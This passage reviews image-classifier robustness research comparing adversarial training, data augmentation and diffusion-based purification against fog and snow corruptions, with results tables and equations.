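Kaufmann and colleagues report a separate accuracy for snow at medium strength. UA2 is their average over eight attacks, which include snow but not fog.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean | Optimised snow | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
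| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.1% | 30.2% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 14.2% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training raises the share of snow images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly from almost none to about one in six, but lowers its clean accuracy by at least 20 points. The choice of norm makes little difference to the result under snow. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base is twice as accurate under snow as the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and it matches an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images. Compared with an ordinary ConvNeXt-base, which has 83.8% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 9.7%, it gains about 13 points of UA2 and loses 8 points of clean accuracy. The smaller perturbation budget used in training may partly explain this better trade-off, but a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 still has only 63.9% clean accuracy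 and a UA2 of 7.9%.

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table without any adversarial training, but its L-infinity accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack, which casts doubt on its other PGD-based scores, including snow. AutoAttack lowered the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. When Kaufmann and colleagues quadrupled the PGD budget from 2/255 to 8/255, the trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9%, but DINOv2 fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%. The larger budget should have lowered DINOv2's accuracy more, so PGD was probably getting stuck. The snow scores of the adversarially trained networks are probably more accurate.

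On CIFAR-10 the choice of norm matters more. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured 24.6% accuracy under medium snow after L2 training and 36.8% after L-infinity training. Their L2 budget was only 0.5, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap. On clean pictures the L2-trained network was more accurate, with 91.1% compared with 85.5% for the L-infinity-trained one.

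### The same network, better and worse

Whether adversarial training looks useful depends heavily on the test. Kaufmann and colleagues included two adversarially trained networks when they compared ImageNet-C with random and optimised attacks.

| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | Random settings | Optimised settings (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
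| L-infinity, 8/255 | 85.1% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| L2, 5 | 89.0% | 43.2% | 13.9% |

L2 training makes the network 12 points worse on ImageNet-C and 12 points better on UA2. The ordinary network drops from 76.1% on clean pictures to 55.2% on randomly corrupted ones, keeping 73% of its clean accuracy. The L2-trained network drops from 56.1% to 43.2%, keeping 77%. It is slightly less sensitive to random corruption, but it still gets more corrupted pictures wrong, mostly because its clean accuracy is 20 points lower.

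The ordinary network is the better choice for a camera that sometimes has to work in sleet but that nobody is attacking. Adversarial training becomes attractive only when someone is searching for the worst case, and even then its score of 13.9% is low.

Whether adversarial training appears to help can also depend on how the results are averaged. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports results for an L-infinity-trained network on CIFAR-10-C. Its mean accuracy over the corruptions was 81.0%, compared with 77.3% for an ordinary network, but its mCE was worse, at 108 against 100. The mCE here is computed by dividing by the ordinary network's errors instead of AlexNet's. Adversarial training cut the error on shot noise, a grainy camera noise, from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53. It raised the error on brightened pictures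 from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. The improvement on noise is larger in percentage points, but the loss on brightness has more effect on mCE because mCE averages the ratios.

### Why fog differs from snow

Fog and snow both change an image by far more than the training budget allows, so the size of the change can't explain why norm-bounded training carries over better to snow. Yin and colleagues look instead at spatial frequency. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad waves, such as a gradual brightening from one side to the other, and high frequencies are fine ones that alternate every pixel or two, as in fur or camera noise. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, and fog and reduced contrast change mainly those. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, so it changes the high frequencies far more than the low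 ones, relative to the photograph's energy in each.

To find out which frequencies a network depends on, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to its test pictures:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of a single frequency with an L2 norm of 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is 1 or −1 at random. The error rates for all $(i,j)$ show which frequencies the network is sensitive to. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made it far more robust to high frequencies and somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. A second test used random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

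Adversarial training can produce this bias because PGD attacks on an ordinary network spread their changes evenly over the frequencies, as noise does. The trained network learns to ignore fine detail, where the attack is strong relative to the picture, and relies more on broad patterns of light and dark. Fog alters those broad patterns. Snow also alters them by whitening the scene, but its streaks are narrow.

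| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial (L-infinity) | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 88.4% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 89.4% |

*Accuracy on random CIFAR-10-C corruptions in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, averaged over five severities. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image transformations, here without its brightness and contrast changes.*

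Relative to each network's clean accuracy, fog lowers accuracy by 6 points for the ordinary network and 15 for the adversarially trained one. Snow lowers it by 11 and 5 points, respectively. Adversarial training therefore makes this network more sensitive to random fog and less sensitive to random snow, although it lowers raw accuracy on both.

Contrast fits the explanation less well. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on contrast-changed pictures by 5 points, less than the 9-point fall on clean pictures. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%, so the average may understate the loss at high severity.

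Their ImageNet tests don't include an adversarially trained network, but training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect. It raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it on foggy ones from 57.2% to 47.4%. They also trained networks with fixed filters applied to the input. A filter that removed only the lowest frequencies raised fog accuracy to 64.6%, while one that removed the high frequencies lowered it to 40.3%. But on CIFAR-10, removing the lowest frequencies lowered fog accuracy slightly, from 90.0% to 88.1%.

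### Tests of the frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise that has the same average strength as fog at every frequency and is therefore mostly low-frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate in fog, which suggests that low frequencies are not the only reason fog is hard to handle.

| Fog severity, CIFAR-10-C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
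|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can safely ignore high frequencies but would miss much of the object if it ignored low ones, because they contain most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random low-frequency changes destroy the normal statistics of photographs. A simpler difference is that fog reduces the contrast of whatever is in the picture, while added noise does not. Two changes can therefore require different abilities from a network even when they have the same strength at every frequency.

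Later work mostly supports the link between frequency and robustness. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), networks that a different training method had made more reliant on low frequencies improved most on high-frequency corruptions, which fits the explanation. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020) reports that limiting the frequencies a network uses inside its layers reduces the weakness to fog and contrast corruptions.

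*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides the most direct recent test, using tasks where texture determines the label. ResNet-50 networks trained on such images relied heavily on low frequencies, and ImageNet-C fog at severity 1 impaired their performance. Removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy by up to 40%. This approach may not suit ordinary photographs, where an object's broad shape often identifies it.

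Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks show a trace of the pattern even in very light fog. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024), a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 at severity 1 labelled 81.1% of pictures correctly under both snow and Gaussian noise, 79.3% under fog and 77.1% under reduced contrast. But accuracy was lower under warping (77.3%) and glass blur (77.8%) than under fog, so frequency is evidently not the only factor.

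All these tests use random corruptions, so the explanation may not apply to optimised fog, where an attacker can change the fog's fine grain as well as its broad shape. The explanation is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that only robustness to fog failed to improve, but nobody has shown that the harmful part of optimised fog is its low frequencies. Another of their results fits it poorly. Training on Gaussian noise in small patches of the picture raised the UAR for optimised fog from 15.8 to 23.9 and lowered the UAR for snow from 11.9 to 10.5, whereas full-picture noise had the opposite effects on random fog and snow.

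### Data augmentation

AugMix, which blends altered copies of a picture, gave the best fog score among the defences that Kang and colleagues tested without adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | UAR, fog | UAR, snow | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 95.1% | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.9% | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion training pictures | 97.1% | 26.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
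| ResNet-18 | 91.6% | 20.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

*These networks trained on all of ImageNet or more, and the test restricts their answers to the hundred ImageNet-100 labels.*

AugMix does not reduce clean accuracy and may well beat L2 training on fog, although its mUAR is less than half that of L2 training. Its accuracy on fog is still poor. Its fog UAR of 28.6 corresponds to a mean accuracy of 0.286 × 449.6/6 = 21.4% over the six fog sizes, compared with 11.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50. In the revised version, AugMix raises UA2 by less than 2 points.

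Augmentation works better when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which blends training pictures with abstract patterns, to L-infinity training at 4/255. UA2 rose from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. A network trained with PixMix alone had a UA2 of 15.0%, though it was also smaller. More data also helped. L2 training at the small budget of 0.5 reached 95.2% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 51.2% with a thousand times as many CIFAR-10 pictures, made by a diffusion model.

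### Larger changes during training

Other methods keep the adversary in training but let it make different kinds of change. Lin and colleagues used a generative network $g$, which draws a picture from a list of numbers $w$. Changing $w$ slightly can alter an object's shape or lighting while the result still looks like a photograph. Their dual manifold training attacks both the pixels and $w$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\Big]$$

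The first term is ordinary adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, and the second trains on changes to $w$ of up to $\eta = 0.02$.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Pixel changes only | 71.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| Generator changes only | 73.9% | 32.3% | 36.7% |
| Both | 74.7% | 36.3% | 50.6% |

*Accuracy under optimised fog and snow on natural photographs of ten classes, measured by Lin and colleagues.*

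Training on generator changes alone works better than pixel training against fog and worse against snow. This is consistent with the idea that fog requires robustness to broad changes, and it is unusually useful evidence because the fog is optimised. The combined method is best on both, but it needs a generator that can reproduce the training pictures, and Lin and colleagues tested it on only ten classes. The ordinary network has low clean accuracy because all four networks trained on pictures redrawn by the generator rather than the original photographs.

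In perceptual adversarial training, a neural network's measure of similarity limits how much the attacker can change an image. Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for this method on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They give the best norm-trained score as 22.6% in one place and 25.0% in another, so the gain is between 1 and 4 points. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised UA2 to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. None of these UA2 averages includes fog.

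In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the values inside a hidden layer instead of the picture. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, reasoned that a failure may be easier to trigger there than through the pixels. They deliberately corrupted a ResNet-50 with hidden triggers, fine-tuned it for one epoch, and tested it on 18 attacks from the revised benchmark. The latent method gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than pixel training at every point they measured. Most of their pixel-trained networks became less robust to the 18 attacks, which seems to contradict Kaufmann and colleagues, but Casper and colleagues see no conflict because some of these networks improved. Briefly fine-tuning a corrupted network is also a much weaker test of adversarial training than a full training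 run. The paper reports averages over the attacks, so the benefit for fog or snow is unknown.

### Updating a network after an attack appears

Dai and colleagues assume that defenders will meet new attacks over time and fine-tune the network on each one. To make that easier, they penalise the distance between the network's raw class scores $h$ on a clean picture and on its attacked copy. Their argument rests on a bound for the gap between the losses under two attacks, where attack 1 is the more harmful:

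$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le M\,(d_1 + d_2) + D$$

Here $d_1$ is the furthest attack 1 can move the scores $h$ of a picture, averaged over a sample of pictures, and $d_2$ is the same for attack 2. $M$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ allows for sampling error. If attack 2 is L2 and attack 1 is snow, a penalty during L2 training reduces only $d_2$ directly. The snow distance $d_1$ may stay large, so the bound doesn't guarantee any transfer.

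In practice the transfer is modest. The penalty raised CIFAR-10 snow accuracy from 24.6% to 28.7% after L2 training, and from 36.8% to 37.9% after L-infinity training. It helped more when Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an L2-trained network on snow, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The share of pictures the network classified correctly under both attacks was 7.85 percentage points higher with the penalty than without it. They didn't test fog.

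Gürel and colleagues check the main classifier's answers against known facts, without changing how it is trained. Their traffic-sign system adds separate detectors for shapes and contents, along with rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal", and weighs all the outputs together. They report that it is more robust than adversarial training to unforeseen attacks and natural corruptions. The method suits road signs, whose shapes are fixed by law, much better than it would a thousand ImageNet classes.

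A developer who only needs a system to work in fog can train it on fog, but fog then no longer tests how the system handles unforeseen conditions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports on a drone detector trained on a mixture of clear and foggy images. It beat the original detector at every fog level, by as much as 0.320 on a detection score that runs from 0 to 1, but scored 9.1% lower in clear weather. In heavy fog it still scored only 0.093, compared with 0.022 for the original detector and its own 0.515 in clear weather.

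## What diffusion purification does to fog and snow

A diffusion purifier's effect on fog and snow depends on how much noise it adds and how probable foggy or snowy images are under its diffusion model.

### How DiffPure cleans a picture

Nie and colleagues describe noising as a process that runs from time 0, the picture as it arrives, to time 1, almost pure noise. DiffPure stops early, at the noise level $t^*$, and gets there in one calculation:

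$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here $x_a$ is the input image, with values rescaled to between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise drawn independently for each value. The schedule $\beta$ sets how fast the noise is added. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, the image fades and the noise grows.

DiffPure then runs time backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps. Nie and colleagues use steps of 0.001, so a noise level of 0.15 takes 150 of them. Each step computes

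$$x(t-\Delta t) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big]\Delta t + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta t}\;z$$

where $z$ is fresh noise and $s_\theta$ is the output of the diffusion network, called the score. The score is the direction in which a picture at that noise level becomes more probable, and the network learns it from clean photographs with noise added. An ordinary classifier labels the final picture.

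The reverse process starts from $x(t^*)$ and never uses the incoming picture again. If the noise has hidden part of an object, the network must generate a replacement. The random numbers also differ between runs, so purifying one picture twice gives two slightly different results.

### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues justify the noising with a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean pictures after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked pictures. Then

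$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\, D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

with equality only when the two distributions are identical. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how different two distributions are and is 0 when they match, so enough noise will bring clean and attacked pictures as close together as anyone likes.

The theorem also holds for foggy pictures, but it doesn't give the amount of noise they need. The simple case of a single picture and its altered copy gives some idea. If the noise has strength $n = \sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ relative to the faded picture, and the change has L2 size $d$, the divergence between the two after noising is $d^2/(2n^2)$. A fog that shifts every value by 0.2 is nearly thirteen times as large in L2 as the largest attack within 4/255, so it leaves a divergence about 160 times as large at the same noise level.

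A second theorem limits how far the purified picture $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean original $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|x_a - x\| + C\,n(t^*) + S\,\gamma(t^*), \qquad \gamma(t^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

where $C$ is about $\sqrt{2d}$ for a picture of $d$ values and $S$ depends on the largest score the network can produce. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so more noise permits more drift. The bound is too loose to predict the actual drift. At the ImageNet setting, the middle term alone is about 143 on the 0-to-1 scale, when no two pictures of that size can be more than 388 apart. The first term, the size of the attacker's change, does not shrink at any noise level, so the bound can't show that purification removes anything.

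The two theorems favour opposite changes to the noise level $t^*$, and the experiments show the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. The best $t^*$ was 0.075 for the L-infinity attack, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for StAdv, an attack that warps the picture. Nie and colleagues infer that stronger perturbations need more noise. By that reasoning, fog would need far more noise than any of these attacks.

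### Fog at the ImageNet setting

For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.15 and use a schedule in which $\beta$ rises in a straight line. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives the usual end values, 0.1 and 20. If the ImageNet model follows them as well, then

$$\int_0^{0.15}\beta(s)\,ds = 0.1 \times 0.15 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 19.9 \times 0.15^2 \approx 0.239, \qquad \alpha = e^{-0.239} \approx 0.79$$

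Diffusion purification multiplies the image by $\sqrt{0.79} = 0.89$ and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21} = 0.46$. Dividing the noise by the image's scale factor gives a relative standard deviation of 0.52 on the −1-to-1 scale, or 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale.

At a single pixel, noise of 0.26 hides both a perturbation of 4/255 (0.016) and a fog shift of 0.2. Averaging over a larger area reveals the fog but not the perturbation. Over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √256 = 16, to 0.016, because the random values partly cancel. A smooth fog shifts all 256 pixels the same way, so its average is still 0.2, twelve times the noise. A fine pattern that alternates between +4/255 and −4/255 averages to zero. Even an observer who knew the pattern and reversed its signs before averaging would get a signal of only 0.016, the same size as the noise.

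| $t^*$ | Noise in one pixel value | Noise averaged over 16 × 16 pixels | Smooth fog shift of 0.2, relative to averaged noise | Fine pattern of 4/255, relative to averaged noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.13 | 0.008 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.011 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.016 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.039 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.61 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

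*Calculated from the schedule above, on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column assumes an observer who knows the pattern.*

The fine pattern disappears because the denoiser was trained on photographs, which rarely contain anything like it. The noise alone does not erase the pattern, since over a whole 224 by 224 picture the same observer would find a signal 23 times as strong as the noise.

Nie and colleagues work out a simplified case, meant as a check on their gradients, that makes this precise. If the clean values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, their formula implies that denoising keeps a share

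$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + n^2}$$

of any shift in the incoming picture. Suppose that the average brightness of a patch varies by 0.2 from one photograph to another, and the strength of the finest alternating pattern by only 0.005. With averaged noise of 0.016, the denoiser keeps 99% of a shift in brightness and 9% of a shift in the fine pattern. Real photographs don't follow a bell curve and the two values of $\sigma_0$ are only illustrative, but the principle should carry over. A denoiser preserves the kinds of variation that photographs normally have, and differences in broad brightness are among the most common.

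Fog also reduces the object's contrast, which may cause purification to damage its details. The lightest ImageNet-C fog leaves 40% of the contrast, so feather markings that differ by 0.1 in a clear picture differ by 0.04 in fog. The noise that purification adds averages 0.065 over a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. This exceeds the difference between the foggy markings, so the denoiser is more likely to smooth them away or redraw them wrongly than clear ones.

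### More noise removes the object first

Raising $t^*$ doesn't solve the problem. It would have to rise to about 0.61 to make the fog as weak relative to the noise as the fine pattern is at 0.15. The noise in each pixel value is then 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. In the lightest ImageNet-C fog, a light wing might differ from a dark background by 0.24, barely more than the noise of 0.20 that remains after averaging over a 16 by 16 patch. Details smaller than the patch, such as an eye or a beak, are lost.

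Even then the fog isn't gone, because a cloud usually covers much more than 16 by 16 pixels. Over 64 by 64 pixels the noise averages 0.05, and the fog shift is still four times as strong. No noise level therefore removes broad fog while keeping the finer details that distinguish one bird from another.

How much noise a picture can tolerate depends on the task. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$ to 0.5, and a classifier was still about 94% accurate at detecting glasses in clean photographs. The diffusion model in that test had learned only faces, whereas an ImageNet model could reconstruct a vague pale shape as any of a thousand kinds of object.

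### Foggy photographs are natural photographs

A better denoiser might not remove the fog either. DiffPure's reverse process moves a picture towards what is probable under the diffusion model, and no step favours a clear view over a foggy one. The model's training photographs include real weather, and ImageNet has classes for snowploughs, ski equipment and mountains, so a misty harbour can be probable too.

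The drawn fog of ImageNet-C differs from real fog, so a diffusion model might replace it with more convincing mist, or with smoke or cloud, which would make the picture more natural without making the object easier to recognise. This is a conjecture, but Nie and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in DiffPure, which they say cannot defend against colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours. Fog is plausibly one of these corruptions, since it makes colours paler and shifts the overall brightness.

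### Flakes and hidden content

Snow differs from fog because flakes are small and can be opaque. A flake that brightens a single pixel by 0.3 is about as strong as the noise at $t^* = 0.15$, so purification may remove it along with the noise. A flake of 4 by 4 pixels with the same brightness is nearly five times as strong as the noise averaged over those pixels, so it should survive. ImageNet-C snow also whitens the scene, and this broad change should survive for the same reason as fog.

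Where a flake is fully opaque, or the program has clipped the pixel to pure white, the original value is lost. The diffusion model would have to distinguish the flake from the scene and fill in what was behind it, using the surrounding pixels. It is unlikely to do so where white specks are plausible. They could be lint on a dark coat, daisies in a meadow or snow in a winter scene. Noise also makes the repair harder because it damages the surrounding pixels the model needs.

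These are inferences from how the method works. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *NAPPure*, placing an optimised 7 by 7 patch in the centre of 32 by 32 pictures. In their traffic sign examples, DiffPure failed badly at restoring what the patch covered. A patch is a harsher test than a snowflake in one respect, because it hides 49 neighbouring pixels at once and leaves little nearby to copy from.

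### Why noise does not screen corruptions

The same weakness appeared in an earlier purifier. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, also used a network that computes scores, but they moved the picture directly along them, without random steps:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + a_{t-1}\,s_\theta(x_{t-1})$$

where $a$ is the step size. Without noise, this withstood most attacks but not a strong one that estimated gradients through the whole purification process. They therefore added Gaussian noise once at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and averaged the classifier's output over ten runs. The noise is meant to "screen out" the attacker's smaller perturbation. It also turns the picture into the kind of noisy input on which the network trained.

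On CIFAR-10-C, the defence did worse on average with injected noise than without it. Yoon and colleagues explain that corruptions, unlike attacks, are not bounded in norm, so the noise does not screen them effectively.

Noise of 0.25 in each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values has an L2 norm of about 13.9, larger than that of even the heaviest CIFAR-10-C fog, so size can't be the whole explanation. Smooth fog concentrates its change in a few of the 3,072 directions in which a picture can change, and in those it is much stronger than the noise, which spreads over all of them.

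Yoon and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds noise only when the incoming picture's score is large, because attacked pictures usually have larger scores than natural ones. This helped on the weather corruptions, probably by sparing many of those pictures the damage of the noise, but it can't remove fog. The second changes how the purifier is trained. The network normally learns to recover the clean picture from a noisy one. The new training alters the picture, for instance with AugMix, before adding the noise. Because AugMix can change a picture a lot, the network's target is the midpoint between the original and the altered copy. The purifier learns to undo some changes that don't look like noise, but its designer has to choose those changes in advance, much as in adversarial training.

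### Guidance from the incoming picture

Plain diffusion purification loses the object when there is too much noise. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, address this with diffusion-driven adaptation, a method for corrupted pictures. It adds noise and removes it as DiffPure does, but after each denoising step it nudges the picture towards the incoming one:

1. From the current noisy picture, estimate the finished clean picture $\hat{x}_0$.
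2. Shrink both the estimate and the incoming picture $x_{\text{in}}$ by a factor $D$ and enlarge them again. This operation, $\phi_D$, blurs away fine detail and keeps the broad structure.
3. Move the current picture a little in the direction that reduces the difference between the two blurred versions.

In symbols, with $x^{\text{new}}$ for the result of the ordinary denoising step and $w$ for the strength of the guidance,

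$$x_{t-1} = x^{\text{new}}_{t-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_t}\big\|\phi_D(x_{\text{in}}) - \phi_D(\hat{x}_0)\big\|_2$$

The guidance preserves an object's outline while the diffusion model redraws its texture, which should work well against noise. But fog is part of the image's broad structure, so the guidance keeps restoring it. Purification may work slightly better on snow, because blurring weakens thin streaks and the guidance then restores them less strongly.

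Gao and colleagues also run the classifier on both the input picture and the purified one and average its confidence in each label, a safeguard that matters more for fog. For example, the classifier might give "truck" 0.5 and "bus" 0.3 on a foggy picture, but 0.2 and 0.35 after purification has blurred the cab. The averages are 0.35 for truck and 0.325 for bus, so the method still chooses the correct label. It can recover from some bad purifications this way without knowing which corruption is present.

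The same safeguard would weaken the defence against an attacker, because the classifier also receives the unpurified picture. If an attack raises the classifier's confidence in a wrong label to 1 on that picture, the correct label gets 0 from it and at most 1 from the purified copy, so it can at best tie with the wrong label. Gao and colleagues designed the method for corruptions, not attacks.

In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to attacks. They found that the damage from adversarial perturbations grows with spatial frequency, while the noise in diffusion purification damages every frequency. At each denoising step, they therefore copy the strength of the low-frequency waves from the incoming picture and keep the positions of those waves within a set range of the originals. This makes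 sense for small pixel attacks, but fog does most of its damage at the low frequencies the method preserves, so the method would probably keep even more of the fog than DiffPure does.

### Estimating the fog together with the picture

Nan and colleagues instead argue that a purifier able to undo a large change by treating it as added noise would be so loosely constrained that several pictures from different classes would count as valid restorations.

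NAPPure narrows the options by assuming that the defender knows the kind of change but not its settings. If a program $A$ turned a clean picture $x$ into the incoming picture $x'$ using settings $\delta$, NAPPure searches for both at once:

$$\min_{x,\,\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,z}\big\|D_\theta(x+\sigma z;\sigma) - x\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\,\phi(\delta) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\big\|x' - A(x,\delta)\big\|^2$$

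The first term measures how well the diffusion model's denoiser $D_\theta$ recovers the candidate picture after the method adds noise to it, since a probable picture is easy to recover. The second term uses the penalty function $\phi$ to discourage extreme settings. The third requires the candidate, after the change, to match the incoming picture. The search starts from the incoming picture with settings that change nothing, then updates the picture and the settings in turn, 500 times each.

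Nan and colleagues tested NAPPure against blur, patches and warping on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and it was more robust than DiffPure against all three. They did not test fog or snow. A version for fog would need a program for $A$, a penalty, and a setting that leaves the picture unchanged. The program could be ImageNet-C's fog formula, whose settings are the fog weight $c$ and the cloud texture $p$. The penalty could be $c^2$, and setting $c = 0$ leaves the picture unchanged. The formula is also differentiable, which the search requires. When a program is not differentiable, Nan and colleagues train a neural network to imitate it, as they did for the patch.

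Three difficulties would remain. First, different scenes can produce the same foggy pixel. In the lightest ImageNet-C fog over a picture containing white, the result is $0.4x + 0.6p$. A dark pixel of 0.2 under thick cloud ($p = 0.7$) gives 0.5, and so does a light pixel of 0.8 under thin cloud ($p = 0.3$). Only the diffusion model provides a basis for choosing between them. Second, if that model assigns high probability to foggy photographs, the search will probably stay near its starting point, where the match is perfect and the penalty is zero. Third, undoing the fog multiplies the remaining contrast by 2.5 at severity 1 and by 4 at severity 5, which also amplifies any JPEG errors.

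For snow, the search would have to find the position and brightness of many flakes, and pixels clipped to pure white contain no information about the scene behind them. For real fog, it would also need the distance to every point. The method also assumes that the defender knows which program the attacker used, which is rarely true. Nan and colleagues relax this assumption by combining several known kinds of change and estimating a weight for each. That version was usually less robust than the one given the correct kind, and fog would have to be among the kinds it combines.

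### Randomness and compression

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, question whether washing out is the main reason that purification resists even small attacks. They compared two CIFAR-10 purifiers, one that drew random numbers both when adding noise and when removing it, and one that drew them only when adding it. They then told the attacker in advance which random numbers the purifier would use.

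When the attacker knew the random numbers used in the noising stage, the second purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the first kept much of its own. The first lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the random numbers for both stages. This knowledge should not have mattered so much if noise worked mainly by masking the perturbation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the randomness chiefly prevents the attacker from finding the most harmful direction.

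Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, found that purified pictures end up further from the clean originals than the attacked pictures were, both in L2 distance and in structural similarity. Purification brought the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones, in line with Nie's theorem. But the sampler that brought the distributions closest was the least robust of the three they compared, so this closeness is a poor guide to robustness.

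Purification also protects the classifier in a second way, by shrinking the differences between similar pictures before they reach it. With the random numbers fixed, purification shrank a cluster of similar CIFAR-10 pictures from an average L2 radius of 1.00 to 0.24. With fresh random numbers each time, copies of a single picture spread out to 3.28. Across a range of samplers and noise levels, stronger shrinking went with higher robustness to attackers who knew the random numbers.

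Neither mechanism seems likely to help much against fog. Random fog is not aimed at the classifier, so the randomness has no aim to disrupt. The squeezing is also uneven. Liu and Wei report that small random changes kept 23% of their size on average, whereas successful PGD attacks kept 99%, so changes in some directions pass through almost intact. By the bell-curve formula, broad changes in brightness should be among them. However, Liu and Wei measured only small changes to pixels, and a purifier may respond differently to changes as large as fog.

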